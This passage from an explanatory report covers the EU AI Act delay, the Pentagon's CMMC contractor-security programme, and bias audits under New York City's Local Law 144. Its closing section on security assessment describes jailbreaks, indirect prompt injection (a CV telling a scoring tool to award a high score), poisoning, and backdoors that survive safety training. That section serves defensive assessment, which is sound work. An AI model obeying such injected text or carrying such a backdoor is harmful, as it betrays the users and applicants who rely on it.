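| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

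According to a Council of the EU document on the proposed delay, no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. An employer that uses a CV tool in December 2026 therefore has no high-risk duties under the act, although the EU's anti-discrimination and data protection laws already apply.

Systems already on sale get a longer exemption. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of an Annex III system on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. The exemption most helps providers whose systems rarely change. The CV vendor would probably not benefit for long, since its supplier will eventually retire the language model. A buyer in 2028 should therefore ask when the tool first went on sale in the EU and what has changed since.

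### Was the delay justified?

Businesses argued that they could not prepare for rules whose details did not yet exist. In July 2025 the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mistral and other European companies called for a two-year pause. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) also cites the lack of finished guidance and harmonised standards as a problem with the original deadline. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, the delay is meant to ensure that standards, guidelines and national authorities are in place before enforcement begins. The European Parliament and Council accepted this reasoning and added that keeping the original date risked increasing costs significantly.

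Opponents replied that the people these systems assess would go without protection in the meantime. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee the EU's privacy rules, raised concerns about the delay. They asked lawmakers to keep it as short as possible and to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Digital rights groups, including EDRi, opposed the wider package as a retreat from existing protections.

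The case for delay is strong where a company depends on something only others can supply. For example, a provider of biometric systems cannot use internal control without standards, and there may be too few notified bodies to assess it. The case is weaker for duties that need no technical standard. An employer can tell applicants that software scores their CVs without a standard, yet that duty was also delayed by 16 months. The delay also favoured companies that had done little to prepare over those that had already paid for compliance.

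The Commission originally proposed to link the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other support, with the current dates as the latest possible start. The final law keeps only the dates. If the standards on bias and cybersecurity are late again, providers will have to comply without them.

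## Self-assessment or outside audit: the Pentagon's contractor security programme

Most providers will assess their own systems under the AI Act, and nobody yet knows how carefully they will do it. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has years of experience with self-assessment. It required its contractors to follow a NIST publication on information security, took their word that they did, and later began bringing in outside assessors. It suspended the outside assessments in July 2026.

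The assessments cover information security, not the behaviour of a contractor's AI, though a planned AI security framework is meant to extend them.

### A contract clause without a checker

NIST wrote Special Publication 800-171 (NIST SP 800-171) for organisations outside the government that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protecting, even though it is not secret. Technical drawings of a weapon are a typical example. The edition that the Pentagon uses, Revision 2, has 110 security requirements on subjects such as passwords, encryption, staff training and visitors.

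A clause in defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors that keep CUI on their own systems to meet these requirements and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The clause therefore specified who had to comply and set criteria that a contractor could fail. Failing them was a breach of contract, but nobody routinely checked whether contractors met them.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) covered ten contractors. The inspectors selected 26 from a list of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, found nine of them suitable for assessment, and added a tenth from an earlier audit.

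| Weakness | Contractors, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Accounts did not lock soon enough after inactivity or failed logins | 8 |
| No consistent multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) | 7 |
| Systems accepted weak passwords | 7 |
| Staff did not fix known vulnerabilities in time | 6 |
| No adequate protection for CUI on USB sticks and other removable media | 6 |
| Users had more access than their jobs required | 3 |

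The sample was too small and not random enough to give a failure rate for all 12,075. Two contractors gave the inspectors reasons for not using multifactor authentication, although their contracts required it. An administrator at one said that it was a financial hardship for small businesses and not standard among them. The other contractor thought it unnecessary because the building had good physical security.

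The contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance and did not always know which contracts involved controlled unclassified information (CUI). Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents, including stolen laptops and network intrusions.

Contractors' compliance remained inconsistent, and the DoD Office of Inspector General issued five reports on it between 2018 and 2023. In an audit of research contractors, the office found that five did not control removable media, four left inactive accounts open, and contracting officers had again not checked compliance.

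### The three levels of CMMC

The Pentagon started the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2020, simplified it after contractors complained about cost and complexity, and completed the main rule in October 2024. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes three CMMC levels, which depend on how sensitive the contractor's information is.

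| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor in the original design | Since 13 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information provided or produced under a federal contract | 15 | The contractor, every year | No change |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | An outside assessor for defence-related CUI, otherwise the contractor; every three years | The contractor, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110 and 24 more | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years | Suspended |

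At every level, the contractor must also affirm each year that it still meets the requirements. The programme manager chooses the level, the solicitation states it, and a bidder must have reached it by the time the Pentagon awards the contract.

The outside assessors are private firms known as C3PAOs (CMMC third-party assessment organisations). The Cyber AB, an accreditation body under contract with the Pentagon, authorises them. Before it can assess others, each firm must meet the 110 requirements itself by passing a Level 2 assessment of its own systems by the Pentagon's assessors.

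Assessors read documents, interview staff and test systems. NIST's companion guide divides the 110 requirements into 320 smaller points, and a contractor meets a requirement only if it meets every point under it. To meet the requirement to limit failed logins, for example, a company must define how it limits them and put that limit in place. A company whose computers lock after five wrong passwords still fails the requirement if nobody wrote the rule down.

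CMMC refers to a fixed edition of NIST SP 800-171, so assessments still use Revision 2, even though NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024. This keeps the requirements stable for contractors but means they are checked against a text from 2020.

The Pentagon planned to introduce the levels over three years. Phase 1, which began on 10 November 2025, added self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 to new contracts. Outside assessments were to follow in November 2026 and Level 3 in November 2027.

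### Working out a score

Suppose a company with 60 employees trains a model to find cracks in photographs of military aircraft parts. The photographs and repair manuals are CUI, so the company needs Level 2.

The contractor can first reduce the work by deciding where to keep the CUI. If it keeps the photographs, manuals and training computers on a separate network, most of the requirements apply only to that network and the people who use it. The CUI then has to stay on that network. An engineer who pastes a page of a repair manual into a public chatbot has moved CUI to an outside company's servers, and the contract clause sets security conditions for cloud services that store it.

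The score starts at 110. The assessor subtracts 1, 3 or 5 points for each unmet requirement, with larger deductions for more important requirements, according to Vivid Technical's *SPRS Score Guide*. A company that meets none scores −203. The scoring method was "not designed to credit partial implementation", according to slides by DIBCAC (2020), the Pentagon's assessment centre, though there are minor exceptions. Two of these apply to the company here, which loses fewer points for multifactor authentication and encryption because it has partly implemented both.

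| Unmet requirement | What the company does now | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Control removable media | Anyone can plug in a USB stick | 5 |
| Scan for vulnerabilities | Staff scan only when they suspect a problem | 5 |
| Multifactor authentication | Only administrators and remote users have it | 3 |
| Least privilege | Every engineer can open every folder | 3 |
| Validated encryption | The company encrypts CUI with a product the government has not validated | 3 |
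| Limit failed logins | No limit | 1 |
| Lock idle screens | No automatic lock | 1 |
| Password complexity | Short, simple passwords work | 1 |
| **Total** | | **22** |

The company scores 88, exactly 80% of the maximum. Final Level 2 status requires meeting all 110 requirements, apart from any that do not apply. Conditional status requires a score of at least 80% and a plan to meet the remaining requirements within 180 days. The company still does not qualify for conditional status, because the programme's rules generally allow a plan to postpone only one-point requirements. The exception is encryption, which a plan can postpone if the company already encrypts the data but uses an unvalidated product.

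The company therefore has to fix the first four items before it can get conditional status. Fixing them raises its score to 104 and leaves encryption and three one-point items for the plan. If it misses the 180-day deadline, its conditional status expires.

Many contractors are much further from the threshold. In a survey of 302 defence contractors reported by MeriTalk, a government technology publication, the average self-reported score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. Only 65% of those who had submitted a score were very or extremely confident that it was accurate, down from 89%. This drop may be a good sign if contractors have begun to check their scores properly. However, a vendor commissioned the survey, and vendors benefit when contractors are worried.

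Contractors carry out "basic" assessments themselves. Pentagon staff can also carry out "medium" assessments, in which they review documents, and "high" ones, in which they watch the contractor demonstrate its controls. Before CMMC became mandatory, figures from these Pentagon assessors suggested that most contractors could not pass a rigorous assessment, according to README's article *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*.

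### The suspension of July 2026

The Pentagon published two memoranda on 13 July 2026, four months before outside assessments were due to become a general condition of winning contracts. The first, signed by chief information officer Kirsten Davies, suspended Phase 2 and all later phases and set up a task force to review the programme within 60 days. It said the existing programme imposed "significant and often prohibitive burdens" (quoted in Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*).

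The second memorandum, from the under secretary for acquisition, allows contracting staff to include only Level 1 or 2 self-assessments in new solicitations. Staff must remove outside and Level 3 assessments from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next administrative modification, according to Crowell & Moring's *Department of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). The old term still binds the contractor until a contracting officer modifies the contract.

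Fuentes and colleagues write that the Pentagon can still demand an outside assessment at its discretion. The Department of War's *About CMMC* page contradicts this, describing a programme that "may only require self-assessments". A prime contractor can, however, ask its suppliers for an outside certificate as a private contract term, and a supplier should check whether its subcontract already requires one.

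The 110 requirements, the duty to report incidents, the self-assessments and the annual affirmations remain in force. The Pentagon can still send its own assessors to selected contractors. During the review, it uses "Brilliant at the Basics", a top-ten list of basic security standards, as a practical benchmark, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

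On 1 February 2026 the Pentagon deleted an older clause on posting scores. Mindcore's *SPRS Score in 2026* reports that some small suppliers concluded from this that scores no longer mattered. Redstone GCI's *SPRS Self-Assessment Requirements Remain for CMMC Despite DFARS Overhaul Changes* points out that CMMC has its own posting requirement. If its contract includes the CMMC clause, the crack-detection company must therefore still enter its result in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), the Pentagon's database of supplier information.

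### Costs and the shortage of assessors

The Small Business Administration estimated that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to Regulatory Oversight, a law firm's publication. The Pentagon's own estimates are lower. Fuentes and colleagues cite about $105,000 for an outside assessment and $148,200 for a small firm's first year of compliance work. PreVeil, which sells security software to small and medium-sized contractors, put the price of an assessment at $30,000 to $50,000.

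These estimates probably cover different things, so the totals are hard to compare. But by both the SBA's and the Pentagon's figures, more than half of a small firm's cost remains after the suspension, because the firm still has to meet the 110 requirements. Contractors with CUI have been required to do most of that work since 2016, so a firm facing a large compliance bill in 2026 may have promised the same measures in every contract it signed for a decade.

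The shortage of assessors is harder to dispute. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. More than 100,000 contractors would eventually have needed an assessment, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. If each assessment took two assessors one week, 633 people would need about six years to assess 100,000 contractors once, but each certificate lasts only three years.

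GAO had warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials expected to manage a shortage by waiving assessments where necessary, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks, and four months later it suspended the outside assessments.

### The responses and the task force

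The task force includes officials from several Pentagon offices, the SBA and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). It asked contractors which requirements cost the most, which ones protect CUI best, and whether self-assessments improve security in practice. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that by September it had received more than 1,100 responses, running to over 10,000 pages. Davies said more than half the respondents supported the pause and some degree of reform. Most respondents were presumably companies that would have had to pay for the assessments, so their support is weak evidence about whether the assessments worked.

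Many groups complained that Pentagon offices label CUI inconsistently, so prime contractors often impose the full requirements on suppliers that may never handle any. Clearer labels would reduce costs without weakening the requirements. The Professional Services Council, a trade association, wanted the Pentagon "to improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements", as quoted in Secureframe's *News updates 2026* (2026). *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that universities asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's experts.

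The task force was due to report by mid-September, but the date slipped. By late October it had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The Department of War's page lists CMMC as paused in Phase 1 and gives no date for outside assessments to resume. Jenner & Block note that officials have also declined to rule out cancelling the programme. A contractor that has already booked an assessor therefore has to decide whether to keep the booking without knowing whether it will need the certificate.

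### Was the pause justified?

Davies argues that an assessment shows only whether a contractor complied on one day. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she told a conference in September, adding that defences have to keep up with attackers who use advanced AI models. She also pointed out that CMMC concentrates on data and does not cover keeping a production line running during an attack. The Pentagon wants more suppliers quickly. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon acted after government research suggested that the rules would drive many businesses out of defence work.

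Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposes any loosening of the standard and writes in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this is the wrong moment for it (Arrington, 2026). The Cyber AB defends the use of private assessors but supports cutting unnecessary costs and duplicate paperwork. It has an interest in the outcome because its role depends on outside assessments.

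The argument about one-day checks is weaker than it sounds, because a self-assessment every three years is also a snapshot, and a less reliable one. If Davies wants continuous checking, the pause has not yet brought it closer. The shortage of assessors is a much better reason for the pause. A contractor that meets all 110 requirements could have lost work just because it couldn't book an assessor.

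Self-assessment also puts honest contractors at a disadvantage. The crack-detection company, which accurately scored itself at 88, cannot win a Level 2 contract until it has paid to fix its weaknesses, while a competitor with the same weaknesses can report a score of 110 and bid immediately. The inspectors' findings suggest that this worry is realistic, though they do not show how many contractors knew they were falling short.

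The Pentagon could have kept outside assessments for the contractors with the most sensitive CUI and delayed them for the rest. PreVeil instead proposes that small firms assess themselves, but back up their answers with evidence and face real consequences for false ones. Either approach would need far fewer assessors than the original plan. Outside assessment also has a weakness, because the contractor pays the assessor, and research on auditors' incentives suggests that this matters.

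### Liability for a false score

A contractor that knowingly or recklessly posts a false score can be liable under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department has pursued such cases under its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative since 2021. Ancitus, a compliance vendor, counts $52 million in cybersecurity settlements from nine cases in the 2025 fiscal year and says whistleblowers started five of the cases.

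In one of these settlements, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. According to the Justice Department, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the correct score was −142, but it did not correct the entry until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The original mistake might have been defensible, but the delay of almost a year after the consultant's warning was much harder to explain.

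Fuentes and colleagues argue that the suspension has increased this risk. An outside assessment would have given a contractor an independent record of its compliance. The executive who signs the affirmation now has to rely on the company's own evidence. Fuentes and colleagues are lawyers who advise contractors on such risks, but their reasoning is sound. An outside certificate would not protect a company that had misled its assessor, but it would make recklessness harder to prove.

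Suppose the crack-detection company's IT manager posts a score of 110 because the company has a written policy for every requirement, and the managing director signs the affirmation without asking whether anyone has tested the controls. The company could be liable if an engineer who knows about the USB sticks reports it. The company would be much safer with a dated record for each requirement that names who checked it, what they saw and when they will check again. It should also correct its score as soon as someone finds a mistake.

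The threat of a lawsuit gives contractors a reason to be careful, but the Pentagon can't use it to find out which of them have weak security today. Nine settlements in a year are few for an industry of about 200,000 companies, and a case usually begins only after an insider speaks up or something goes wrong. By then, someone else may already have the photographs and repair manuals.

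## Auditing a system for bias

A bias auditor, unlike a CMMC assessor, examines an AI system's decisions and compares how the system treats different groups of people. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing what to compare and getting usable data.

The main example of bias auditing is New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required audits of some software that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must publish the results, so outsiders can check how the audits work in practice.

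### From groups to results

Suppose a New York department store uses the CV-scoring tool to shortlist warehouse staff and hires an auditor. The auditor first needs to know which groups to compare. Local Law 144 requires comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. Combinations matter because a tool can have acceptable results for women and for Black applicants overall while rejecting most Black women.

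The auditor then chooses an outcome, such as being shortlisted. If a tool produces only scores, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer may use a different cutoff. If the store interviews only the top tenth of applicants, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while nearly everyone interviewed is a man.

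The data can come from the store's own records, from several employers that use the same tool, or from an artificial test. The store's records are usually the best evidence of what happened to its applicants, but many applicants don't state their race or sex. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software to automate the city's required tests, list data requirements and data reliability among the problems they encountered.

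The auditor can then calculate some of these measures for each group:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | People selected ÷ people who applied |
| Scoring rate | People who scored above the median ÷ people scored |
| Impact ratio | The group's selection or scoring rate ÷ the highest group's rate |
| False rejection rate | Qualified people rejected ÷ all qualified people |
| False selection rate | Unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people |
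| Difference in error rates | One group's error rate − the other group's |

The store's tool selects 80 of 200 men and 42 of 150 women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, and the impact ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70.

The choice of measure can change how serious a result looks. In the parcel company's first test, the tool rejected 15% of qualified women and 8% of qualified men, a difference of 7 percentage points in false rejection rates. Qualified women were almost twice as likely as qualified men to be wrongly rejected. But the tool selected 85% of qualified women and 92% of qualified men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.92.

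A useful report gives the number of people behind each rate, the source and dates of the data, the version of the tool and the number of people whose group is unknown. It should give the worst result as well as the overall one. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade each risk by its worst test result because an average can hide a serious failure. Their example concerns privacy, but the same reasoning applies to bias.

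### The four-fifths rule and small samples

Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 is general evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Illegal discrimination can be absent at a ratio of 0.70 and present at 0.85.

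With few applicants, chance can easily move a ratio across the threshold. The table shows the store's result alongside results for a much smaller and a much larger sample. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying ratios that fit the data.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 4 of 15 | 0.67 | 0.25 to 1.81 |
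| 80 of 200 | 42 of 150 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.95 |
| 800 of 2,000 | 420 of 1,500 | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.77 |

In the smallest sample, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.83. In samples of that size, a tool that gave every applicant the same 40% chance of selection would produce a ratio below 0.8 for one sex or the other about six times in ten. With 200 men and 150 women, this would still happen about one time in ten. The store's result is therefore fairly good evidence that its tool selects women less often than men, but it doesn't establish whether the true ratio is below 0.8.

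Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing unreliable ratios, but applicants in the smallest groups may never learn how a tool treats them.

A good ratio also doesn't show whether a tool selects the right people, because choosing people at random would produce a ratio close to 1.0 in a large enough sample.

### Why fairness measures conflict

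Suppose the store's recruiters now read all 350 applications themselves. They judge 100 of the men and 30 of the women to be qualified, mainly because fewer of the women have a forklift licence.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 150 |
| Qualified | 100 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 60 | 18 |
| Unqualified and selected | 20 | 24 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 28% |
| False rejection rate | 40% | 40% |
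| False selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of selected people who are qualified | 75% | 43% |

An auditor who compares the tool's error rates would find no difference between the sexes. An auditor who compares selection rates would report that the tool shortlists women at 0.70 times the rate of men. A third auditor might point out that a shortlisted woman is much less likely than a shortlisted man to be qualified, which could lead recruiters to distrust the women on the list.

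To equalise the selection rates without changing the results for men, the tool would have to select 60 women, 18 more than before. If those 18 included all 12 of the qualified women it had missed, the error rates for men and women would differ, because the tool would reject 40% of qualified men and no qualified women.

A better tool would not remove the conflict. If *q* is the share of a group that is qualified, *m* the false rejection rate and *s* the false selection rate, then:

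selection rate = *q* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*) × *s*

If *m* and *s* are the same for both groups but *q* differs, the selection rates must also differ, unless the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless. Even a perfect tool would select 50% of the men and 20% of the women here. When the error rates are equal and *q* differs, the share of selected people who are qualified (the last row of the table) can match only if the tool never selects anyone unqualified.

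An audit standard therefore has to specify a measure. Error rates make sense if there is a trustworthy record of who was qualified. But if the recruiters undervalue women's experience, a tool that copies their prejudice will look accurate. Selection rates avoid this problem because nobody has to judge who is qualified, but they cannot show whether a gap comes from a biased tool or a real difference in qualifications. The EU AI Act leaves the choice to the provider, while New York City requires everyone to use selection and scoring rates.

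### What Local Law 144 requires

The employer or employment agency that uses the tool must make sure the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The vendor has no such duties, although it usually controls the model and much of the data an auditor would need.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the department store's recruiters never see CVs that score below 60, the tool is covered. A competitor that uses the same tool but gives the score no more weight than a recruiter's opinion can decide that it needs no audit.

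An auditor is not independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The published summary must include the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, and the number of people left out because their race or sex was unknown. It must also state where the data came from and when the employer started using the tool.

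The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so the store can publish its 0.70 and keep using the tool. It risks a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day only if it skips the audit, the publication or the notices. The city expected publicity to reduce bias, since applicants could avoid employers with poor results and employers would prefer fairer tools.

A rejected applicant could still use a poor ratio as evidence of discrimination under other laws. *Null Compliance* (2024) puts the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year and notes that discrimination cases can cost far more. An employer with bad results may therefore find it safer to break the audit law than to obey it.

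### What the published audits show

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

In the earlier study *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, a much better result than the 53%. The gap is partly because the 53% is a share of audits. One audit can contain more than a dozen ratios, and a single low one is enough to include the whole audit in the 53%. The later study also covered many more audits.

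Neither figure shows how common biased tools are, because employers might publish only good results. In a companion study, some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the researchers began their search, but the researchers could not establish why.

The data behind the ratios is also often incomplete. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants. Suppose another 30 people applied to the department store without stating their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 42 of 180 and the impact ratio to 0.58. If the tool selected them all instead, the ratio would rise to 1.0.

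Gerchick and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case assigns all the missing applicants to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

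About 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little historical data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit tends to produce good ratios whatever the real tool does, because random scores don't depend on which group an applicant belongs to.

Auditors can also pool data from different jobs and employers. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and 40 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women for office jobs. The impact ratio is 0.5 for each job, with women disadvantaged in warehouse jobs and men in office jobs, but 1.0 when the auditor combines the two jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) recommends measuring each position separately and finds that the city's example appears to merge all the data. An applicant reading a published audit should check whether it covers the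 job and the employer in question. That can be hard, because 62% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied did not identify the job.

### Compliance and enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

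| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer broke the law or was not required to comply. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about restaurants or small shops.

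The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) could investigate, but it mostly waited for complaints. A spokesperson said the agency had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, so they have little reason to complain. Mayuga (2025), then the agency's commissioner, told the city council in June 2025 that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to build it.

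In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also placed test calls to the city's 311 helpline. One caller was told to complain to the employer, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the agency.

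All 32 companies had published something, so they were probably among the more careful employers. The review provides much less evidence about employers that published nothing.

The agency replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technology experts. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

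A new commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over in 2026 with a larger budget and a reputation for tough enforcement. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), given in May, lists actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. In April, he argued in *Remarks as Prepared* (Levine, 2026) against relying on disclosure to protect people from powerful companies. He was talking mainly about prices and wages set by algorithms, but Local Law 144 also relies on disclosure.

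Enforcement may still increase. By October, Levine's AI strategy emphasised using existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

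### Federal policy on disparate impact

In law, a practice has a disparate impact if it appears neutral but disadvantages a protected group, even if no one intended it to. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. An applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the same purpose.

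An impact ratio is a natural first piece of evidence in a disparate-impact case, and for decades employers calculated it partly to avoid trouble with the EEOC. That risk has fallen since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The EEOC later told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

The order did not repeal Title VII, so rejected applicants can still sue, and New York City's own human rights law also covers disparate impact. Employers have less reason to audit their tools to satisfy the federal government, but they still need to know what a private claimant or a local agency might find. Publishing a poor ratio is somewhat less risky than it was in 2024, though it still gives claimants useful evidence.

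Federal law limits how an employer can fix a poor ratio. Since 1991, it has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-off scores because of race or sex, so the department store could not lower the pass mark for women from 60 to 50. It could instead ask whether warehouse staff need a forklift licence when they apply. If the store can train a new employee in a week, it could drop the requirement for everyone. More women would then qualify without the tool treating any applicant differently because of their sex.

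## Auditing a system for resistance to attack

Past records help a security tester less than they help a bias auditor, who can learn a lot from the applications a company has already received. The most damaging input may be one that nobody has sent yet, so the tester has to search for ways to make the system fail. If the search finds nothing, the system may be resistant to attack, or the tester may have stopped too soon.

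### The main kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on AI. An attacker may want to stop a system from working, make it give wrong outputs, learn private information from it, or use it for a purpose its operator forbids.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a finished system misreads it | Patterned glasses that fool a face-matching tool |
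| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the model itself | False hiring records that teach a CV tool to favour one college |
| Data extraction | Gets a system to reveal information from its training data or from files it can read | A chatbot that repeats a customer's address |
| Model extraction | Learns about a model's design or parameters by sending it queries | A rival that reconstructs part of a scoring model |
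| Direct prompt injection | Words a request so that a language model ignores its rules | A user who talks a chatbot into giving forbidden help (a "jailbreak") |
| Indirect prompt injection | Puts instructions into material that the model will read | A CV that tells the tool to award a high score |

Indirect prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. The attack often harms the model's user, who may never see the malicious text. The danger is greater when the model runs an agent, because an attacker may be able to control the agent's actions through the text it reads.

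Poisoning can be very hard to find by testing. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a fault that stays inactive until an input contains a secret trigger. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors can survive later safety training, and that theorists have described undetectable ones, though these may not be practical. An assessor therefore also needs to know where the model and its training data came from.

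The 2025 edition gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, which makes assessment reports that use the codes easier to compare. It covers agents only briefly. NIST says the November 2026 draft concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December. Until it publishes the final text, the 2025 edition is safer to cite in a contract.

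Neither edition lists everything to test. An attacker with a stolen password doesn't need to fool the model, so an assessment must also cover ordinary computer security, which guides such as the Cyber AI Profile address.

### From threat model to retest

Suppose the CV vendor turns its scoring tool into an agent that reads applications, scores them, looks up applicants' records and emails candidates to arrange interviews. The parcel company wants a security assessment before it switches the agent on.

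The assessor starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. One likely attacker is an applicant who wants an interview and can only submit a CV. Another is a thief who also submits a CV but wants other applicants' home addresses. A third is a dishonest employee of the vendor who can alter the training data. The parcel company cannot give the assessor access to the vendor's training records, so the assessment does not cover attacks by the employee, and the report has to mention this.

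Testers need access to the agent with the same filters, tools and permissions that it will have in use, because a test of the language model alone would reveal little about them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes two forms of one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, so a test of one form does not show how well the other resists misuse.

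The parcel company gives the testers a copy of the system filled with invented applicants, so that a successful attack exposes no real person's data. It also lets them read the agent's instructions and filter rules. A real applicant could not normally see these, but they might leak, and having them partly makes up for the testers' limited time.

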